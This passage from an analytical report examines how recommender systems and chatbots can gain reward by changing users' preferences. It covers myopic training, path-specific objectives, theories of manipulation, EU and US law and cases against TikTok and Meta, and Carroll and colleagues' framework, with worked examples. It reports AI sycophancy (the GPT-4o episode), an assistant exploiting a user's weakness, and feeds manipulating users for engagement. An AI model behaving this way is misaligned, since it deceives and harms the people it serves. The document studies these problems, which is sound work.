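Training a system to be myopic does not guarantee that it will behave myopically, as the cooperation tests showed. Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that a learner that makes a sacrifice is gone before the benefit arrives. For a recommender, this would mean regularly swapping users between rankers. Context swapping nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the tests, but it did not work well in the toy news service.

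Short horizons also leave most of the other problems unsolved. Myopic systems still change people, as the amplification model and Carroll and colleagues' simulation both illustrate. They can exploit weaknesses that users already have, as the therapy assistant did with a single reply. They also lose the potential benefits of planning, such as choosing the shorter video that makes a viewer glad to return.

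OpenAI chose the opposite remedy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the GPT-4o episode, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer horizon helps when users come to regret what they first approved. Suppose 90% of users approve of a flattering reply today, but they act on it, it goes badly, and only 40% approve of each of the next three replies. Approval over the four replies totals 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.1, whereas honest replies with a steady 70% approval would total 2.8. Training therefore favours honesty if it counts all four replies rather than only the first.

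But if flattery makes users more dependent on the assistant and approval stays at 90%, flattery scores 3.6, which makes it the higher-scoring option over the longer horizon too. A developer therefore needs to know whether users come to regret flattery or become dependent on it before choosing how far ahead the system should optimise.

### Objectives that ignore gains made through the user

Another remedy keeps the long horizon but changes what counts as a gain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts by identifying the parts of the world that a system should not use as a means to its reward. It calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to say what state the part should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Its main example is a user's preferences.

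Let a be an action the system is considering, and ā a default action. Let Z(a) be how the user's preferences would develop after a, and Z(ā) how they would develop after the default. The two objectives are

usual objective: expected reward from a, with preferences Z(a)

path-specific objective: expected reward from a, with preferences Z(ā)

The second objective scores an action by what it would earn if it had all its effects except those on the user's preferences. In the two-strategy example, steering would still earn 0.3 less than ordinary content in each of the first two steps, or 0.2 per step. The other eight steps would count as 0.5 each, as if the user had not changed. Steering therefore scores 0.4 + 4.0 = 4.4, which is less than the 5.0 for ordinary content.

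Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and takes the short way. A robot with the path-specific objective evaluates every route as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

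The objective removes a recommender system's incentive to create a gambling habit, but the system can still profit from a habit that already exists, including one that its own recommendations created as a side effect.

The designer also has to choose the default. The designer can hold the user's preferences as they are at the time of each decision, forecast how they would develop naturally, or simulate how they would develop under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a version of the toy news service. Each slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

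The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it does it little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives mixed support. The ranked feed did not measurably change party loyalties, but it did shift some opinions about current events, even though X's published score does not reward changing opinions.

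Applying the method to real people is also difficult because a company would need to know how preferences would have developed under the default, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't establish these effects over more than one step, so the company would have to rely on a simulation of its users. If the simulation were wrong, the system could still be credited with gains that came from changing its users.

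An earlier proposal rewards a system according to a frozen model of the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with this approach. A user who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations suited to their old tastes. Updating the model before each decision avoids this, but the updated model would include any changes the system had already caused. Carroll and colleagues instead penalise the changes, which requires a standard for judging which are acceptable.

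Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest ranking items with several models together, each representing one group with an interest in the outcome, such as users, creators or society at large. Only the model for users would be myopic, so that the others could still plan ahead. But creators' income also depends on what users like, so a model that maximised creators' long-run earnings could gain by changing users' tastes unless the designers prevented that too.

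Designers must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their version of the news service, they treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service. In the simulation, loyalty grows only when users click on recommendations. On a real platform, people also return out of habit or because their friends are there, and a system that could still gain through loyalty would have a strong incentive to make their visits compulsive.

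## When influence counts as manipulation, in ethics and in law

A system that gains by changing its users isn't always manipulating them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of software that chooses the order of students' maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it. Manipulation therefore requires some further condition, and philosophers disagree about what that condition is.

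Four invented cases show where they disagree:

- Loneliness feed: a video feed learns that a user watches for longer when lonely, and on lonely evenings it shows the videos that keep such viewers watching.
- Music service: a streaming service detects that a listener seems low and plays more cheerful songs, although the listener hasn't asked for this.
- Outrage feed: a social media feed promotes posts that make people angry, because angry people reply and replies have a large weight in the score.
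- Fitness app: a user asks an app to push them to exercise, and it learns which messages get them to go running.

### Hidden influence, faulty reasoning and indifference

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, work openly, through argument and threats respectively. Manipulation in this sense does not require a lie. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who deliberately stops another person from boarding a plane by talking about recent crashes that really happened.

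The loneliness feed fits most of this definition. The viewer doesn't know that the feed treats lonely evenings differently, and loneliness makes it harder to stop watching. It is less clear that anyone intended this. The fitness app's user knows that the app is pushing them, so it doesn't manipulate them, at least while its methods are as open as its aim. The music service hides what it is doing, but cheering someone up doesn't obviously exploit a weakness or change a decision. The case would be different if the service cheered listeners up in order to sell them a subscription.

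A common objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people can manipulate one another openly. A man who sulks until his sister agrees to visit is manipulating her even if she knows exactly what he is doing. Similarly, many users know that feeds promote arguments, and reply anyway. If manipulation must be hidden, such a feed stops manipulating users once they read how it works, even though it may still provoke them just as effectively.

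Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, whether or not the influence is hidden. Roughly, beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit the person's reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. The ideals are those the influencer accepts, so someone who spreads a false rumour in good faith is mistaken rather than manipulative. The sulking brother is manipulative if he wants his sister to feel guiltier than he thinks she should. A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet isn't necessarily manipulative, even though it works through fear and gives smokers no new information, because the fear fits the danger.

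By this standard, the engineers behind the loneliness and outrage feeds are probably not manipulators. They wanted longer viewing and more conversation, and need not have wanted anyone to reason badly. The designers of the music service aren't manipulators either if they sincerely think that cheerfulness is always better, even when they cheer up someone whose friend has just died. But the fitness app's designers might be. If the app tells a user who misses one run that they are letting everybody down, its designers are trying to make the user feel guiltier than the situation warrants. The user's request to be pushed doesn't obviously excuse that.

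Michael Klenk's definition doesn't require a bad aim either. He says manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. An engineer could test a ranker for this indifference by swapping a video for one with the same predicted response that the user has less reason to watch. If the score stays the same, the user's reasons don't affect the ranking. Any system that ranks purely by predicted engagement will fail this test. The loneliness and outrage feeds therefore count as manipulation, provided the company aims to keep people watching or replying. So does the fitness app if it sends whichever message produces the most runs, but not if its designers chose messages that remind users why they wanted to run.

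The weakness of Klenk's definition is its breadth. A folk fan counts as manipulated when an engagement ranker recommends a concert, even though the concert is exactly what they want. The music service also counts as manipulative, because a cheerful song doesn't reveal any reason to be cheerful. Klenk's supporters can accept this and say that manipulation is sometimes harmless, but then a regulator who shows that a feed is manipulative still has to find out whether it is harmful. Indifference may also be a matter of degree. A ranker that gives some weight to survey answers and taps on "not interested" responds a little to users' reasons, and its designers could make it respond more.

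### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four dimensions that could be used to define manipulation by AI systems and examine how to measure each, but they don't choose one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward. This incentive alone isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also arise without the incentive, since a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels and web pages it trains on.

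Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand its behaviour as part of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects an objective. This doesn't imply consciousness. Requiring intent excludes accidents. A system that tries actions at random may once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward, but it would be odd to call this manipulation if the system never does it again.

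Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded, while those who know but don't agree are being coerced. This leaves out users who know that a feed provokes them and dislike it, but keep scrolling. They haven't been persuaded or coerced, because Carroll and colleagues take coercion to mean leaving someone with only one acceptable option.

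Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on warning people about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. The loneliness feed would not meet this definition, because most people know that the company behind a video app wants them to keep watching, and only the feed's method is hidden. Excluding it seems wrong, since knowing what a company wants doesn't help people resist a technique they have never noticed.

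Harm is the hardest of the four to define without taking sides. One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but applying this requires judging what would have happened otherwise and which outcome is better. Sparr trained one simulated recommender to polarise its users and another to do the opposite. Both were equally deliberate, so a definition that includes harm could distinguish them only through a judgement about polarisation. A definition that leaves harm out could group together cases that many people would hesitate to put in the same category, such as a gambling stream and making organ donation the default, which raises the number of donors largely through inertia.

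| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness feed | Longer viewing | Disputed | High | Likely if viewing replaces sleep or company |
| Music service | Only if mood affects its reward | The designers' | High, unless the service tells listeners | Usually none |
| Outrage feed | More replies | Disputed | Medium, since users may know the general pattern | Some, such as anger that users would rather avoid |
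| Fitness app | More runs | The designers', at the user's request | Low for the aim, possibly high for the methods | Low, apart from injuries |

The fitness app shows how much depends on exactly what a user has agreed to. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes customisation, in which the user chooses a setting, from adaptation, in which the machine changes its own behaviour. The app involves both. The user chose to be pushed, which may well express a desire they endorse on reflection, but the app then adapted to which messages were effective. If this user turns out to run most after a remark about their weight, the original request probably doesn't cover making such remarks. The designers could fix this by listing the kinds of message the app may send and letting users cross some out.

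The music service is the reverse case, because the listener never agreed to anything but probably isn't harmed. The service could remove most of the objection by asking for the listener's consent.

### Whether an optimiser without intentions can manipulate

A system's designers sometimes plan the manipulation, as Sparr's simulation illustrates. The loneliness and outrage feeds are harder cases because the software found the pattern in the data, and nobody wrote a rule that mentions loneliness or anger.

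Whether such software has intent depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues describe one by Hal Ashton, based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The outrage feed could have shown other posts, and it records replies, predicts them and gets a higher score for them. By this definition, it intends to get replies but doesn't intend to make anyone angry, because it doesn't predict anger.

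Another definition they discuss, by Kenton and colleagues, leads to a different conclusion. Under it, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. If angry people stopped replying and the company retrained the ranker on new data, the ranker would soon stop promoting the posts that anger them. In this sense the outrage feed does rely on anger, even though no part of its score refers to anger. But the change happens during training, so the "system" has to include the training process as well as the ranker that runs on a given day.

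The best argument that an optimiser can manipulate people starts from its effects on them. If a recommender exploits a viewer's loneliness to keep them watching all evening, the effect on the viewer is the same whether an engineer wrote the rule or the software learned it. Like a human manipulator, the software also learns what works on a particular person, uses it selectively and drops it when it stops working. And if only deliberate influence counted as manipulation, a company could avoid the charge by letting training find the methods and deliberately not examining them.

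The best argument against calling a recommender system a manipulator is that "manipulation" is an accusation, which only makes sense against someone who can consider another person's reasons and decide to ignore them. Slot machines are built to exploit gamblers, but people blame the makers, who set the odds, rather than the machines. A ranker can't regard loneliness as a weakness or think that a viewer ought to go to bed. On Noggle's definition it can't manipulate anyone, because it has no ideals for people to fall short of. Calling the software a manipulator may also draw attention away from the company that built it.

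The two sides can agree on how to judge the company, which is more useful than settling what to call the software. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate, and that it is enough to intend some goal and be reckless about how to reach it. A company that wants longer viewing and lets its software use whatever means work fits this description, especially once its own research has shown what those means are. Carroll and colleagues also stress that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

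On this view, an investigator should find out what the company knew, what it could have checked and what it did afterwards. The question about software matters most when a company took reasonable care and its system still learned to exploit people, because there might then be nobody to blame for the damage.

### Conditions the law requires

Laws also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom does not require intent. The rules that apply to recommender systems vary just as much.

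| Rule | Intent | Covertness | Impaired decisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulative techniques | Partly | Not required | Required | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| EU Digital Services Act, interface design | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| EU Digital Services Act, systemic risk | Not required | Not required | Not required | Risk of harm |
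| EU Digital Services Act, feed without profiling | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| California and New York, addictive feeds for minors | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Negligence, as in the Los Angeles verdict | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers exploiting weaknesses due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

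The ban is closest to the definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, but it also requires harm and doesn't require the influence to be hidden. The Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so the outrage feed would not be exempt merely because users had read about it.

The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is necessary, but the ban also applies to techniques that distort behaviour without having that as their objective, and under the preamble the provider need not have intended the harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, interprets "purposefully" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, and argues that a system can have intent without reasoning as a human does. If courts agree, the ban could cover techniques that a system discovered in training, but it will miss most of what an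 optimiser learns by itself if they require that a person had the purpose.

The harm requirement is likely to be the main obstacle in practice. The music service and the fitness app cause too little harm to meet it. The loneliness feed may do serious damage over several years, but each evening's loss is small, and someone would have to prove that the feed caused the cumulative damage. Loneliness is also not clearly one of the weaknesses covered by the second ban. The preamble's examples include extreme poverty and membership of a minority.

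Separately, the Act bans emotion recognition systems at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are generally legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk and requires whoever uses one to tell the people exposed to it. These rules cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a brain signal. A music service that read moods through a camera or an EEG headband would have to tell its listeners. The loneliness feed probably would not, because it infers loneliness from what people watch and when, even though a company could use knowledge of someone's mood in the same ways in both cases.

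### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, has three relevant rules. The first bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions. A regulator need not prove harm or intent. The rule plainly covers a misleading button, but it is less clear whether it covers the order of posts in a feed. It doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

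The systemic-risk rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies that run these services must assess the risks that arise from their services' design, including their recommender systems, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. These duties apply whether or not a feed manipulates its users, so a company that fails to study or reduce the harm can break the rules even if its feed hides nothing and exploits nobody on purpose.

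The same large services must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. This protects users who switch to it from the kind of targeting in the loneliness feed. But a service could still rank posts in this version by average engagement. In the worked example, that kept the gambling stream from gambling-prone users but gave everyone the outrage clip. The law doesn't make this version the default, so it helps only people who look for it.

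### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has concentrated on systemic risk. On 6 February 2026 it announced preliminary findings against TikTok, in proceedings it had opened in 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It said such features put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. This resembles the impulsive process in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people go on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The Commission wanted TikTok to switch off infinite scroll after a time, add effective breaks, including at night,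 and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The term "addictive design" has no precise definition, as Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*. People often class it as a "dark pattern", an interface trick that serves the provider. Isola argues for examining how the features, the user data and the ranking work together to keep people on the service. Users keep scrolling partly because they don't know when the next good video will come, much as gamblers keep playing a slot machine. If she is right, an investigator who examined each feature separately could find no manipulation in any of them and so miss the problem.

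In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion.

The latest findings, from 6 November 2026, concern TikTok's ranking itself. In its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the Commission found that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed and its "not interested" button did too little, because the ranking gives viewing time more weight than users' requests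 to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based ranking of a major platform. They also said that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards. This is close to Baron's idea of recklessness and Klenk's idea of indifference, because the complaint is that TikTok took too little care, and regulators do not have to prove that it wanted to make users miserable. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change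 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

Removing viewing time, one of the most ambiguous signals, would not fully solve the problem the Commission describes. Someone with an eating disorder may deliberately like videos about extreme diets, so TikTok would still need some check on the content or on how often it repeats.

All these findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If its final decision goes against a company, the Commission can fine that company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

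### US state laws and the 2026 trials

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for users under 18 unless a parent agrees. Neither law requires evidence that a feed is addictive. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that chooses or orders other people's posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions for things like search results and accounts the user follows. The definition therefore covers a personalised feed whatever it is optimised for, even if it accurately maximised each teenager's own happiness. A feed that showed every teenager the same outrage clip would fall outside the definition because it isn't personalised.

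With a broad rule like this, nobody has to prove what a ranker was intended to do or whom it harmed, but teenagers also lose recommendations that suit their tastes unless their parents consent. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's restriction on feeds while an industry group challenged the law. New York's restrictions begin 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

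The trials have relied on older legal ideas. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, so it requires neither hidden influence nor intent to harm. According to the Associated Press's summary, the jury's view was that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users "without concern for their well-being" (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). This view combines a deliberate aim with indifference to its consequences, much as Baron and Klenk do.

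The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube did the same a few days later.

The Los Angeles cases have produced only one verdict, which is under appeal. The next trial was to hear the claims of two teenagers who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with both, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, then settled during jury selection in early November. About 9,800 personal injury cases are still pending in state and federal courts, according to Bloomberg figures in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Settlements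 don't establish whether a company broke the law, so the remaining plaintiffs have only that one verdict to cite.

State governments have obtained far more money. A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the verdict in Kaley's case, and Morris gives the penalty as $375 million. On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every other state and territory over harm to teenagers. The Korea Times puts the settlements at up to $18 billion, while *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives $17.1 billion. Florida rejected the deal as too small. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, but it will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements. In October a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta over data privacy and hate speech, not compulsive use.

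### Proving what a feed did

Proving that a feed manipulated one particular person is difficult under any of these laws. Courts often judge deceptive marketing by how a reasonable person would react. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that this test no longer works when a company tailors a message to one person at one moment. A company may also produce so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later. Willis adds that most US laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as important evidence.

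In the loneliness feed, every video shown on a lonely evening might be harmless, and nothing on the screen would look unusual. An investigator would have to compare that evening's videos with what the same user saw on other evenings and what similar users saw, using data that only the platform holds. Asking users doesn't help much, because they may be wrong about how the system works and tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether something influenced them.

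Courts and regulators can demand evidence that outside researchers rarely get. The Commission used TikTok's internal data and documents for its February findings, and Kaley's lawyer could show the jury Instagram's projections of time spent. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its design is fair, rather than users having to show that it is unfair.

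## Which preferences count when the system has changed them

Proving that a feed changed someone's tastes does not show that the change was bad for them, and the user might disagree that it was. In the two-strategy example, steering turned a user into someone who gives 0.9 units of feedback at each later step. Suppose feedback accurately measures how much the user values what they see, and that the original user would have valued the later content at only 0.1 a step. Judged by the new tastes, ten steps of steering are worth 7.6, against 5.0 for ordinary content. Judged by the old tastes, they are worth 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.2. Both figures for steering are correct, so more data about the user would not settle whether the change was bad for them.

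*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) provides a framework for such cases. A person in state θ has a reward function R_θ, which gives the value they place on each thing the system might do. The system's actions can change θ, so the value of an action can depend on which state's reward function is used to evaluate it. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have. Whoever builds the system then has to choose which reward function to use to score each step.

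### Three cases and four standards

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which turns him back.

| | Value to Bob as he was | Value to Bob once converted |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |

A second case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In the third case, a news reader finds clickbait more appealing than ordinary news until they have seen some clickbait. They then trust the feed less and value everything in it less. The table shows what a system would do under each of four standards, assuming that Bob starts out opposed to conspiracy theories and the news reader sees two articles.

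| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait |
| Final | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until just before the end | Shows news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Those he or she would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |

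A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period in effect uses the preferences held at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Over two steps, converting Bob yields −100 + 100 = 0, less than the 20 from leaving him alone. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, every policy that maximises the total over a long enough period will change the person, because the higher average eventually makes up for any fixed loss from making the change.

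This standard can show that Bob is better off only if the numbers are right and 100 units mean the same to him before and after his conversion. If the original Bob knew that his −100 would be outweighed, he could report −1,000 to protect himself, and the converted Bob could then raise his own figure. The framework has no rule for where these increases should stop.

The case for final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. For example, a news reader who has learned to distrust clickbait rates it low, so the system avoids it. But a system can also earn approval by changing the preferences people judge by. By Bob's final preferences, showing him conspiracy theories even once scores 100, while leaving him alone scores 10. In Derek's case, the system lets him stop writing just before the end, so that he longs to be a poet again when he judges his years as one. Carroll and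 colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training chatbots, where people rate a reply after it may already have flattered or misled them.

Judging outcomes by users' initial preferences gives the wrong answer if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, even though this standard seems to remove the incentive to change anyone. The system then shows him conspiracy theories for as long as he uses it, and if he loses interest on his own, it converts him back. The standard can also lead the system to change other people. Because of Derek's original ambition, the system pushes him into a life that he then values at −10 a step.

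Scoring each step by the preferences a person would have had without the system allows for preferences to change as people grow up. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective uses this standard when the default is how preferences would develop naturally. The standard can fail in the news reader's case. The reader would never have learned to distrust clickbait without seeing it, so the system scores every piece of clickbait by the tastes of someone who hasn't learned to distrust it.

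### Preferences about preferences

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An app can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will want such nudges, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. No formula that uses only these numbers can select nudges for Diana without also selecting conspiracy theories for Bob. Anyone who thinks the system should treat the two differently must be relying on some other fact about them.

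That fact might be a preference about preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires. Even while tired, Diana may wish she were someone who wanted to exercise, whereas Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. The framework lets people value actions but not directly value a change from one set of preferences to another, which the paper lists as a limitation. Letting people value such changes would separate the two cases.

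But a thorough conversion changes both a person's preferences and their preferences about those preferences. The converted Bob may be glad that somebody changed his mind, and hope never to go back. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argues that preferences about preferences can be a basis for judging welfare as long as they don't change along with the preferences they are about. Bob's do, so we would still have to choose between his old and new preferences about preferences.

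Using only the original preferences about preferences avoids this difficulty, but it can keep people from harmless things they would come to enjoy. Someone who thinks pop music is beneath them, and would hate to become a fan, would never hear songs that they would have enjoyed for years.

### Changes that every version of the user would accept

Another approach is to require agreement between the old self and the new. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have distorted that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend his test to whole policies. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

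expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every state θ the person could reach

If several policies pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some selves without being worse for others.

In the two-strategy example, if ordinary content counts as inaction, the system may not steer the user, because the original user values steering at 1.2 and ordinary content at 5.0. Suppose instead that the two weak items are chess lessons and the later items are chess videos. The original user would value the videos at 0.6 a step, and the changed user would value ordinary content at 0.3 a step. By the old tastes, the lessons and videos are worth 0.4 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.2, compared with 5.0 for ordinary content. By the new tastes, they are worth 7.6, compared with 3.0. The system may therefore teach chess, because the user prefers it by both the old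 and the new tastes.

Under this test, the system correctly leaves Bob and Derek alone and shows the reader news. But the test also rules out nudging Diana, and in many real cases it would rule out everything except inaction. Part of the reason is that every self the person could become has a veto, including selves that will exist only if the system creates them. The converted Bob can therefore block a policy that leaves the present Bob better off than inaction would.

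Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also object that the test is too cautious, though their explanation is slightly off. They write that inaction always passes because it leaves preferences unchanged, but in the 2024 framework preferences can change without the system. Inaction passes because the test compares it with itself.

Pettigrew's own theory of how people should choose for their changing selves is less strict, since it takes a weighted average of what the selves value. Suppose the changed user in the original steering example again values ordinary content at 0.3 a step. If the new self has weight w, steering is worth 7.6w + 1.2(1 − w) and ordinary content is worth 3.0w + 5.0(1 − w), so steering wins when w is above about 0.45. The method gives a definite answer only after somebody has chosen w, and the dispute is about how much weight the new self should get.

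### Estimating how a new policy would change people

All these standards need an estimate of how preferences would change. In a 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way for a platform to estimate this from its own logs before it releases a new policy.

First, they assume a rule that links preferences to choices. As in the amplification model, each user and each item has a vector, and the item's value to the user at time t is the dot product **u**ₜ·**x**. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to

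(the item's share of the list) × e^(β **u**ₜ·**x**)

where a larger β means more predictable choices. The rule makes it possible to work backwards from choices to preferences. If a list contains equal numbers of concerts and documentaries and the user picks concerts 73% of the time, then concerts must be worth 1/β more, because e/(1 + e) = 0.73.

Next, they train a neural network on the logs. The network uses the lists a user has seen and the choices they made to estimate the user's next preferences as a set of probabilities. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made, so the method doesn't require observing preferences directly.

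The network can then simulate how users would respond to a policy that has not been tried on them. The new policy produces a list based on a real user's history, the network predicts the user's choice, and the program adds the list and the choice to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how the user's preferences would change.

Finally, the platform compares this path with preferences that it considers safe. The measure is

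D = sum over t of the expected value of (**u**ₜ·**x**ₜ − **u**ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·**x**ₜ)

Here **x**ₜ is the item the user chooses under the new policy, **u**ₜ the preferences the policy has induced, and **u**ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ the safe preferences. D is therefore engagement under the induced preferences minus the value of the same items under the safe preferences. Carroll and colleagues define safe preferences in two ways: as the user's initial preferences, and as the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

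If we treat the initial preferences as safe in the two-strategy example, steering has D = 6.4. The initial and steered preferences both value the first two items at 0.2, so those steps add nothing to D, and each of the other eight adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Ordinary content has D = 0 because it doesn't change preferences.

To train a system that avoids such changes, they add the value of its choices under safe preferences to its reward:

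reward = (value now) + ν × (value under safe preferences)

The value under safe preferences equals engagement minus D, so this is the same as maximising (1 + ν) × engagement − νD. Steering scores 7.6 + 1.2ν and ordinary content scores 5.0 + 5.0ν, so the penalty deters steering when ν is above about 0.68. Their full version has two such terms, one for each kind of safe preference.

### What the simulation found

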